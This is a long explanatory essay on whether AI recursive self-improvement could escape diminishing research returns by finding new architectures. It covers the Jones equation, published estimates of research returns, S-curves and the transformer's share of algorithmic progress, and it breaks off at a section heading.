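# Can recursive self-improvement escape diminishing returns by discovering new abstractions and architectures?

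## Recursive self-improvement and the argument for an escape

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help produce better AI systems, which in turn help produce still better ones. AI companies already use their models to help develop new ones, and forecasters disagree about how far the process can go. The main reason for doubt is that research in most fields yields less per unit of effort as it goes on, so a system that speeds up AI research might only exhaust the easy improvements sooner. One reply is that these diminishing returns hold within a given approach, and that capable AI systems could restart progress by finding a different one.

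### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A network's architecture specifies which operations it performs and how they connect. Most current language models use some form of the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central operation, attention, computes how much each earlier word in a text should count towards predicting the next one.

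The weights start random. In pretraining, software runs enormous amounts of text through the network, measures the error in each prediction of the next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Later stages train the model on narrower material. Many use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as a mathematics problem, an automatic check scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

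A company can get a better model by using more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It can also raise its algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Both have grown fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010. As a simple measure of the gain from algorithms, it reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

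Finding those better methods also takes computing power. To test an idea for a new architecture, a researcher trains one small network with the change and another without it, compares their errors, and repeats the comparison at larger sizes, because a gain in a small network can vanish in a big one. Experimental compute is the computing power used for these trial runs. It makes up most of the total. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

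AI systems already take part in much of this work. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Séb Krier (2026) mentions that they help filter training data, write code and build experimental setups. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives other examples in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Researchers used AI in 2016 to find better rules for adjusting a network's weights, and in 2022 to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training. By 2026 AI systems were running series of experiments to improve other AI systems.

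In July 2026, OpenAI reported in a post quoted by Cunningham and colleagues that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure measures an input, the amount of work OpenAI hands to its models, so it doesn't show how much better the next model is as a result.

### From Good's explosion to a question about returns

The idea of recursive self-improvement is much older than the practice. The timeline of early arguments about AI in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) goes back to a 1951 text by Alan Turing, who thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they began to think. The standard statement of the argument came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine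 as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good also briefly discussed new architectures. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what principles its successors would follow, since machines would be designing them. He assumed that better principles existed and that machines would find them. He also skipped a step when he wrote "unquestionably", because a machine's ability to design a better one doesn't determine how much better the new machine will be or how much harder the next improvement becomes.

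Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the idea from 2001 on. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he listed "recursive self-enhancement", added hardware and the speed of transistors relative to neurons among the reasons AI systems might pass the human level very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues credit his writings of 2001 and 2008 with popularizing the term "recursive self-improvement", and think it plausible that he coined it. In a blog post of 1 December 2008, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he went further, arguing that if a process that is good at improving other processes works on itself, its progress should either flatline or shoot upwards ("FOOM"). He thought progress at anything like a human pace extremely unlikely.

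Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the choice between those outcomes as an open quantitative problem. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much further an AI system improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. The Chicago pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes.

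Yudkowsky then sketched a position for each range of k, without claiming that intelligence behaves like uranium. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. The argument for it is that most searches involve exponentially many possibilities, so an amount of work w yields an improvement of only log(w). Reinvesting that improvement gives log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first two values are 6.908 and 6.915, and later values barely change. In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and AI adds gradually to ordinary economic growth. In the "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1. The argument for it is that people have compounded their discoveries for millennia without being able to enlarge or speed up their brains, while an AI system could use its discoveries to make such improvements to itself.

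Some writers have built an escape from diminishing returns into the concept of recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, described it as getting "better at getting better" and as, in theory, not subject to diminishing returns. But even if the term covers only processes that escape diminishing returns, whether any real process qualifies is still an empirical question.

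### Four terms that the debate runs together

Current usage is no more consistent. Ord applies "recursive self-improvement" to everything from people doing nearly all the work to AI systems doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon taper off. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and his colleagues define four narrower terms to use instead.

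A *feedback loop* exists when a system's outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies arguably have feedback loops, and AI has had them for a long time.

*R&D automatability* is the point at which AI systems can, on their own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers for the same cost. The term refers only to what the systems are able to do, so a company might pass this point and still employ human researchers because of regulation or because new tools spread slowly.

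*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up, even if outside inputs such as human labour and training compute do not grow.

*Intelligence explosion* has a strict mathematical sense here: AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

None of these guarantees the next. Good infers an explosion directly from automated research, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that this inference fails if the difficulty of finding ideas rises fast enough, or if an input that AI systems cannot supply becomes a bottleneck. A laboratory could automate all its research and still see progress slow. Ord distinguishes the last two terms. He shows that capability can grow faster than any exponential and still be finite at every date. For capability to become infinite at a finite date, the generation time, which is the time between one AI system and its improved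 successor, has to shrink rapidly towards zero. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, since some limit would intervene first.

Escaping diminishing returns therefore requires much less than an explosion, since progress only has to avoid slowing down once outside inputs stop growing. In economists' growth models, progress on fixed inputs holds a steady pace only under exact parameter values, so in practice it either accelerates and sustains itself or gradually slows.

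### Krier's statement of the escape

Krier, who writes on AI policy, considers the escape argument as an objection to his own view. In his essay, he mainly argues against a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI capabilities that also transforms the whole economy. He agrees that AI assistance will shorten the time needed for a given gain in capability, but he lists several constraints on the process. Training runs cost huge sums that revenue must eventually justify. If AI systems automate 95% of the work, the other 5% can limit the pace. Better models also have to reach users before they change much. The last constraint is diminishing returns "within any given paradigm", which he thinks are visible nearly everywhere.

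A paradigm in this sense is a family of methods that share an architecture, a training method and a way of measuring progress. Krier distinguishes paradigm exploitation, getting more out of an existing paradigm, from paradigm generation, which he defines as creating genuinely new abstractions and putting them to productive use in training and research. Cleaner data or faster code for the same kind of network would count as exploitation. An abstraction is a general concept or method that makes many later problems easier, such as attention or learning from automatically checkable rewards. Because the definition of paradigm generation requires productive use, a proposal that no laboratory builds into a working model does not qualify.

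He thinks that current systems are particularly good at exploitation, especially where feedback is plentiful and easy to read, but he is "less sure" that this skill carries over smoothly to generation. He calls the first point an intuition and offers no measurements for the second. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that AI assistance should help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run more efficiently, and less where checking takes many, as in designing architectures. They too present this as reasoning from first principles and ask for data on it. If they are right, the work that AI systems speed up most differs considerably from the work that an escape would need.

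Krier describes diminishing returns within the current paradigm. One could object that recursive self-improvement is itself the way out, because sufficiently capable systems would identify "entirely new abstractions and innovative architectural approaches". Krier expects a version of this in the coming decade, at first through what he calls a "cyborgian dynamic", in which researchers use increasingly capable AI agents on problems that neither could solve alone.

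An example from earlier in his essay suggests why he still expects no overnight change. In the 1990s, the Indian pharmaceutical industry got around the bottlenecks of Western drug development by inventing far cheaper manufacturing processes. Although this was a truly new approach, it took years of trial, regulatory work and institutional change to reshape the industry.

### The five premises

Krier gives the escape only a few sentences and does not set out what would have to be true for it to work. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

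1. Returns diminish within a paradigm more than across paradigms.
2. Much better approaches exist.
3. AI systems can find them.
4. Researchers and AI systems can test and adopt them with the compute and data available.
5. Each discovery speeds up the next enough to continue the process.

Premise 1 is needed because switching paradigms only postpones the slowdown if new paradigms become scarce as fast as improvements within one do. Premise 2 concerns what there is to discover, regardless of who discovers it. If present methods are already close to the best possible, greater ability will not help. Krier's doubt about exploitation and generation is relevant to premise 3. Premise 4 covers the case where a better architecture is never developed because nobody can afford the trial runs needed to show that it is better.

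Premises 1, 2 and 4 could hold even if people did all AI research. Human researchers found, tested and adopted a better architecture in the transformer, for example. Premise 5 makes the process recursive, and without it the other four support a much weaker conclusion than an escape from diminishing returns.

Suppose that an AI system spends two years finding a new architecture, that each further paradigm takes three times as much research work to find as the one before, and that each discovery doubles the speed of research. The second discovery then takes three years, the third four and a half, and the fourth almost seven. The first four premises hold throughout, yet progress still slows. The first discovery brings a single jump to a higher level, followed by longer and longer waits. A company could shorten the waits by adding researchers and computers, but AI already progressed that way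 before it could improve itself.

If we exchange the two numbers, the work doubles each time while research becomes three times as fast. The first three waits are then two years, sixteen months and just under eleven months, and the entire infinite series would take six years if nothing intervened. Both cases start with the same discovery after two years, and they differ only in whether research speeds up by more than the difficulty grows.

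A process that passes this test at first may later fail it. Cunningham and colleagues describe temporary "growth spurts", which arise when AI systems improve one part of the work and leave another untouched. Suppose a training method has two necessary steps that each use half of the compute. If AI systems make one step ten times as efficient, the whole method becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Making that step a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain to 1.98 times, and no improvement to that step alone can take it past 2. A natural ceiling has the same effect. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

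A single jump could still be large. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold annual gain for algorithms, so a new architecture that made training ten times as efficient would deliver about two years of progress at once. The early stage of a spurt would also look just like an escape, because progress would be speeding up in both cases.

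## Diminishing returns within one approach and across successive approaches

Premise 1 of the escape argument is that returns diminish more within one approach than across successive approaches. Economists have a standard equation for how quickly research gets harder, and researchers have fitted it to cases ranging from the whole American economy to a single chess program. Most of the periods they studied include changes of approach, so their estimates mix diminishing returns within an approach with those across approaches.

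### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues write it in this form:

(rate of improvement in A) = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and L is the amount of research labour. The left side is how much A rises in a year.

The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much adding researchers speeds up the work at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress made in a year. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number yields only about 1.5 times as much progress, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

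The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder improvement becomes as A rises. If β is 0, a team of constant size raises A by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, that team's percentage gain shrinks as A grows, and only a growing team can keep the gain constant.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is L^λ × A^(−β). If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling A lets those chips do twice as much research, then L is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which means that the return to research, r = λ/β, exceeds 1.

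With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. Raising β to 0.8 lowers r to 0.75, and each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take less than four years in the first case and about ten years in the second.

The return to research, r, is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When efficiency and effort both grow at steady exponential rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from past human research, before AI systems do any research alone.

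The threshold of 1 holds only if A and AI labour grow in proportion. Cunningham and colleagues use a fuller condition that multiplies r by how much efficiency adds to AI capabilities and by how much those capabilities add to research.

### Estimates from the economy, chips and software

The best-known estimates of diminishing returns come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors. The paper compares the growth of research output with the growth of research effort in the American economy as a whole and in particular industries. Cunningham and colleagues summarise it as finding that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, existing technology makes further improvement harder, so steady growth takes more and more research.

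For the whole economy, Bloom and his co-authors put r at about 0.32. They measured output as total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain, which grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014. Research effort, measured as spending on intellectual property divided by the wages of educated workers, grew by 5.15% a year over the same period. Simply dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.27, close to their figure.

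Computer chips show that β can be above 0 while r is still high. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) cite Davidson's earlier estimate that r has been about 7 for computing hardware over its history, and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both figures may be somewhat too high. If λ is 1, an r of 5 means a β of 0.2. Chip research got harder, but each doubling of cumulative spending still halved the price of computing about five times.

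Software is closer to recursive self-improvement. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-estimates r for the American economy and adds estimates for five software fields. The ranges in the table's last column are 90% intervals. SAT solvers are programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best solution to a problem under linear constraints.

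| Field and period | Measure of progress | Measure of research effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | Total factor productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 |
| Stockfish chess program, 2013–2024 | Computing needed for a given playing strength | Tests of proposed changes per day | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Efficiency doubles every 9 months | Authors of papers | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
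| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Efficiency doubles every 11 months | Authors of papers | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Efficiency doubles every 2 years | Authors of papers | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Efficiency doubles every 6.3 years | Authors of papers | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

The chess figure has the best data. Stockfish is an open-source program, and its developers record the strength gained from each version and the number of tests they run. These records gave Erdil and colleagues 255 measurements of progress and a daily measure of effort. They found that this history is most probable with a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48. With those values, each doubling of efficiency would cut the growth rate by about 6% if research were fully automated. The standard error is too large to rule out an r above 1.

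For each of the last four fields, they had only one average rate of progress. They started from a deliberately vague assumption, which gave r a 90% chance of lying between 0.027 and 37.5, and updated it using that rate. The resulting medians all exceed 1, but only the SAT interval lies wholly above 1. The SAT estimate also has a questionable basis. Its two-year doubling time combines a statement in another paper's abstract, that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

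Eth and Davidson took the vision estimate as their main guide and adjusted it by judgement. They raised it by up to a factor of two because better training combines with improvements made after training, such as better prompts and faster ways of running a model. They raised it by about another factor of two for new capabilities, which a measure of efficiency doesn't include. This gave an r of roughly 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because all past progress took place while computing power was growing, and their scenario holds it fixed. The whole range therefore depends on adjustments that nobody has measured.

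### How fast algorithms improve now

Cunningham and colleagues make a simpler estimate for current language models. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that research effort does too, since staff and chip stocks have both grown at about that pace. Dividing one rate by the other gives an r of 1, which is the threshold.

The result is sensitive to the first number, and published estimates of it vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of a threefold gain per year for pretraining alone. They also cite two estimates for the whole process of building a model, one of 3.5-fold and another, from February 2026, of tenfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. If research effort does triple each year, a 3.5-fold gain implies an r of 1.14 and a tenfold gain implies an r of 2.1.

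Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain from two Meta model families. Their central estimates range from fourfold to eightfold a year. One of the four intervals ranges from onefold, which means no progress, to tenfold. Under the same assumption about effort, that interval corresponds to values of r from 0 to 2.1.

Part of the disagreement arises because the gain from a better algorithm can depend on the amount of training compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without various past innovations. At a very small scale, about 10^15 arithmetic operations, the combined innovations made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older architecture that reads text one word at a time. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold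 gain over roughly a decade. Cunningham and colleagues report Gundlach's yearly efficiency gains as 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. If effort triples each year, those rates give an r of 0.37 and 0.83, respectively.

If the gains from algorithms depend on scale, r isn't a property of algorithms alone. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals T × A or T × T, whichever is smaller, where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until T increases. They also suggest a more hopeful reading, in which researchers had an incentive to look for methods that work well at large scale because their companies' compute was growing. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might have found methods that use it better.

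### What is wrong with the data

Estimating r requires knowing how much research went into the progress, which is hard to count. Ideas often come from neighbouring fields. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Researchers had developed these for image recognition, so a count of papers on language would leave out that work. Counting staff at AI companies would also leave out the university research those companies drew on.

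Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow measure of effort often grows much faster than a broad one, because it starts from a lower base. For the same progress, faster growth in effort gives a lower estimate of r. Companies have been growing faster than academic research, so an estimate that counts only company staff and chips, like the one for current language models, may be too low.

A more basic problem is that the American productivity figures provide little evidence that research drives productivity. When Erdil and colleagues tested whether research effort had any influence on productivity in this data, they could not rule out that it had none (p = 0.13). Effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation was 0.97, which made the 67 years of data equivalent to about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The estimate of 0.25 is reasonable if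 one already believes that research drives productivity.

Estimating r by dividing two growth rates can also give a badly wrong answer. For Stockfish, this shortcut gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the value from the full analysis, because effort and progress did not grow at steady rates. For computer vision, the two methods nearly agree. Cunningham and colleagues used the shortcut for language models and got an r of 1. If it overestimated r by the same factor as it did for Stockfish, the corrected value would be about a third.

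Another difficulty is that research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies spend efficiently, that share also measures how much extra labour contributes, so doubling labour with fixed compute multiplies total research effort by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The effective return for automated research is then a third of r, which lowers the median for computer vision from 1.44 to 0.48. The estimates for the fields closest to modern AI would fall below 1, although the SAT figure would still be about 1.2.

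This adjustment assumes that compute stays as important as it is now. Eth and Davidson argue that it might not, because more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each trial run needs, and abundant AI labour could design better experiments and stop failing ones early. Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil and his co-authors worked, is more cautious in its summary of their results, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* It notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar speeds, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, some of the progress these estimates attribute to research effort came from better chips.

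The studies also measured different quantities from the one the equation needs. AI labour grows in proportion to A only if A measures how efficiently a company can run its models. The vision data measures how efficiently researchers can train them, and the reinforcement learning data measures how much practice a model needs. An r above 1 for either therefore gives some support to the idea of acceleration, but does not by itself meet the condition.

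The equation may also be a poor guide to automated research. Jones designed it for an economy in which productivity grows by a percent or two a year, but here it is applied to research labour that multiplies by large factors within a few years. It sets no limit on how much work people or machines can do in parallel, so it implies that enough AI researchers could make any amount of progress, however short the time. In practice, some experiments have to wait for others to finish. The equation also counts researchers without directly accounting for their ability, and cleverer researchers might contribute much more than the same number of ordinary ones.

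Finally, AI agents may run out of ideas sooner than humans do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements for little money, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 in labour for each 1% of extra speed. The test directly measures AI returns within one approach, and they diminished much faster than human returns. However, the agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about agents in general.

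### S-curves and their envelope

In the Jones equation, research is one continuous process that gets steadily harder. Many technologies develop less regularly. A new approach improves slowly while people learn how to use it, quickly once they have, and then levels off as it nears its limits. Performance plotted against effort therefore forms an S-curve.

Suppose a paradigm can raise efficiency at most tenfold, and a team covers half of the remaining distance each year, measured in doublings. After the slow start, efficiency grows by a factor of 3.2 in the first year, 1.8 in the second, and 1.3 in the third. A larger team would reach the limit sooner but couldn't pass it. Near the top of the curve, r approaches zero, whatever it was earlier.

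A new paradigm begins another S-curve with a higher limit. A smooth line drawn along the tops of successive curves is called their envelope, and it can keep rising even though every curve beneath it flattens. Premise 1 is that returns fall more steeply along each curve than along the envelope. This is plausible almost by definition once a paradigm has matured, because a flat curve yields no further gains. But even if the premise is true, the envelope itself could bend upwards, run straight or level off.

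Observers can easily mistake the returns within one approach for the returns across successive approaches. Someone who measures r in the steep part of an S-curve will find a high return and may expect it to last, while someone who measures near the top may conclude that the whole field is exhausted. Growth in computing power can mislead observers in a similar way. Eth and Davidson point out that each increase let researchers try algorithms that had been impractical before, so researchers may have been collecting the easy gains at each new scale. If the stock of chips were fixed, there would be no new scales, and returns could diminish much more steeply than in the historical data.

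A new approach may also soon stop improving. Eth and Davidson estimate how fast a very different kind of AI might improve using a study of many families of algorithms over several decades. On problems with very large datasets, nearly half of the families hardly improved at all. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled in less than a year. If a new paradigm is like a family drawn at random, there is almost an even chance that it will bring one jump and little further progress. However, researchers do not choose at random, and they would probably drop an approach that stopped improving.

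### When successive paradigms speed progress up

Suppose each paradigm raises A tenfold, finding the next one takes m times as much research effort as finding the last, and research labour grows in proportion to A. After each paradigm, there is ten times as much labour to do m times as much work, so the next paradigm takes m/10 times as long to find. Progress along the envelope therefore accelerates only if m is below 10.

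Suppose the first paradigm takes two years. If m is 5, the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months, so efficiency rises 10,000-fold in less than four years. If m is 20, the same four paradigms take two, four, eight and sixteen years, a total of thirty years. If m is 10, each takes two years.

Premise 1 can be true in all three cases because, even when m is 20, the next paradigm yields a tenfold gain, while refining an exhausted one yields almost nothing.

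The threshold of 10 depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the next paradigm raises A tenfold. If it raises A only threefold, there will be only three times as much labour to look for the paradigm after it, and the threshold drops to 3. The second is that ten times the labour does ten times the work. With λ at 0.6, it does only about four times the work, so m has to be below about 4.

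The example is the Jones equation taken in large steps, so r can be converted into m. With λ at 1, m equals 10^(1/r), so an r of 1 gives an m of 10. The r for Stockfish corresponds to an m of about 16, and the r for computer vision to about 5. Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, 0.5 to 2, corresponds to an m from 100 down to about 3. For the American economy, with r at 0.25, each tenfold gain would take 10,000 times as much effort as the last.

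### Whether the estimates already include new paradigms

This translation works only if the historical estimates include changes of paradigm, and they mostly do. This is a serious problem for the escape argument, because if the measured r already reflects what past researchers gained by switching paradigms, the prospect of new paradigms gives no reason to expect a higher r in future.

The clearest example is Stockfish, a chess program whose efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues chose a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps, and made sure the data they tested it on included this one. Their r of 0.83 therefore reflects a change of approach, and it is still slightly below 1.

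Language models have also undergone a major change in architecture, from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found that this change accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains they measured at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain were 1,000-fold, for example, the new architecture would have contributed a factor of about 145 and everything else a factor of about 7. Most of the remainder came from a better rule for dividing compute between enlarging the network and training it on more text.

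If r for language models is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and 72% of the gains behind it came from the transformer, then the same research effort without the transformer would have brought an r of only about 0.28. This figure is rough because it combines two studies with different methods and ignores the effort that went into finding the transformer. It supports premise 1 by suggesting that returns within a paradigm are much lower than returns across paradigms. But it also weakens the escape, because it means that the field needed an exceptional new architecture just to reach the threshold.

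The American economy has the longest record and includes many more changes of approach. Between 1948 and 2014 it gained the transistor, the jet airliner, the personal computer and the internet, yet its r was still only 0.25 to 0.32. That data is weak, so I would be wary of the exact figure.

 

Even so, a long series of major new technologies was not enough to stop research effort from growing several times faster than productivity.

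One reply is that new ideas are combinations of old ones, so the supply of possible ideas grows as people make discoveries. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Martin Weitzman developed this view in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), arguing that growth is limited by how many of these combinations people can develop into something usable. In AI, developing a combination also means paying for trial runs. The growing supply of combinations is a good reason to doubt that AI research will run out of things to try. It is much weaker evidence that r will rise, because past researchers combined ideas too, and estimates of r already include any benefit from doing so.

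Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl took this further in *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (2018) by building combinations of ideas into the Jones model and examining what would happen if AI could predict which ones were most likely to be valuable. This reply is stronger because earlier researchers had no such help, so the record of their work can't already reflect its effects.

Its force depends on whether AI's predictions keep improving. If one in every thousand combinations that researchers test is useful, and AI raises this to one in a hundred, each new paradigm arrives ten times sooner. But m is unchanged, so if the waits between paradigms were getting longer before, they still do. If every tenfold rise in A also doubled the share of tested combinations that are useful, ten times the labour would find twenty times as much. The threshold for m would then rise from 10 to 20, and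 a field like computer chess, with an m of about 16, would accelerate. No estimate of r measures whether AI predictions improve in this way.

One remaining reply is that the AI record is too short to settle the question. The vision estimate covers ten years and the reinforcement learning estimate four, and each gives a single average rate of progress. For language models, one change of architecture accounts for most of the measured gain. To estimate m, researchers would need to compare the effort behind several successive paradigms, but so far they have only one large transition. The short record weakens the cases for and against escape equally, because one transition is as compatible with an m of 5 as with an m of 20.

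## What a new architecture can change, and how much room is left

Premise 2 of the escape argument is that much better approaches exist. Nobody can test an architecture that hasn't been invented, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have measured how much earlier changes helped and compared current training methods with the human brain, which seems to learn with far less computation.

### Four kinds of gain

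If a company trains larger and larger networks of one design on more and more text, their prediction error falls along a smooth curve. Researchers describe the curve with a scaling law:

error = E + a × C^(−b)

C is training compute. E is the floor, the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can reliably predict whether "tea" or "coffee" comes after "she ordered a cup of". The other term is the part of the error that more compute can remove. The number a sets its size, and b, the scaling exponent, sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. In the examples below, C is measured in multiples of the compute used in a reference training run, so C = 10^5 means 100,000 times as much.

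An architecture that lowers the coefficient a gives the same advantage at every scale. Suppose b is 0.05 and a new design cuts a by 10%. Matching it with the old design would take about 8 times as much compute, since 8^(−0.05) ≈ 0.9. The factor is so large because the curve is flat, so even a small drop in error requires much more compute.

Raising b gives an advantage that grows with scale. If b rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the old design needs C^0.2 times as much compute to match the new one. It needs no extra compute at the reference scale, 10 times as much at C = 10^5, and 100 times as much at C = 10^10.

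An architecture can also lower E by letting the model use more of a text, though it can't remove true randomness, such as the result of a coin toss. Someone who has read a whole novel can guess its next word a little better than someone who has read only the last page. Suppose that using more text lowers E by 0.05. If the removable part of the error is 0.5, this is a 10% cut, and the old design would again need about 8 times the compute to match it. If the removable part is 0.1, it is a 50% cut, and the old design would need about a million times the compute. If the removable part is 0.05 or less, the old design couldn't match the new one with any amount of compute.

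Finally, a new method can give a model an ability, or a source of training signal, that doesn't show up in the curve, which measures errors in predicting text. For example, reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve long mathematics problems without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

Self-sustaining acceleration has to work without growth in outside compute, which limits how much a higher b can help. On a fixed stock of chips, C hardly grows, so a higher b gives a one-time improvement, just as a lower a does. The advantage keeps growing only if companies buy more chips or get more training out of the ones they have.

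### What the transformer changed

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured gains in language models to the transformer. They ran two sets of experiments that help separate a lower *a* from a higher *b*.

In the first set, called ablations, they changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the way it encodes word positions, the steps that keep its internal numbers in a stable range, or the rule for adjusting its weights. Most of these components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 times.

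For the second set, they trained three families of networks with between about 1.6 million and 29 million weights and fitted a scaling law to each. One family used modern transformers, another used transformers with four components put back to an early style, and the third used LSTMs. The fitted value of b was 0.093 for the modern transformers, 0.089 for the early-style ones and 0.067 for the LSTMs, so several years of improvements to the transformer barely changed b. These values imply that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 1.9, but its advantage over the early transformer by only 1.1.

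The LSTM had the lower a. If the fitted curves held far below the tested scales, the LSTM would be the better design for any training run under about 10^13 operations, and anyone who compared the two designs only on runs that small would have rejected the transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between network size and amount of text gave a 3.7-fold gain, and all the other changes together gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, less than a sixth of the older 22,000-fold estimate.

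The factor of 352 comes from a long extrapolation, since the 2023 figure is roughly 100,000 times the compute of Gundlach and colleagues' largest runs. When they changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at a scale they had tested, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to train transformers at scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on doing the same for LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might have had a steeper curve. The transformer's large share of the gains is more robust than any of these totals, because the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every variant they tried.

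They conclude that progress in algorithms comes in rare architectural transitions separated by long periods of small refinements, and that future progress may similarly depend on fundamentally new designs. In 2016, when LSTMs were a standard choice for language, a design that would eventually be hundreds of times as efficient was within reach. That is the best historical evidence for premise 2, but it can't show whether another improvement of that size remains.

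A change in b also makes progress look steadier than it is. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that all use the same current design. Their efficiency seems to rise by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, purely because the models are growing, but it doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer of the same size. Measured algorithmic efficiency can therefore keep rising smoothly for years after the last real discovery.

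### Whether new architectures usually change the slope

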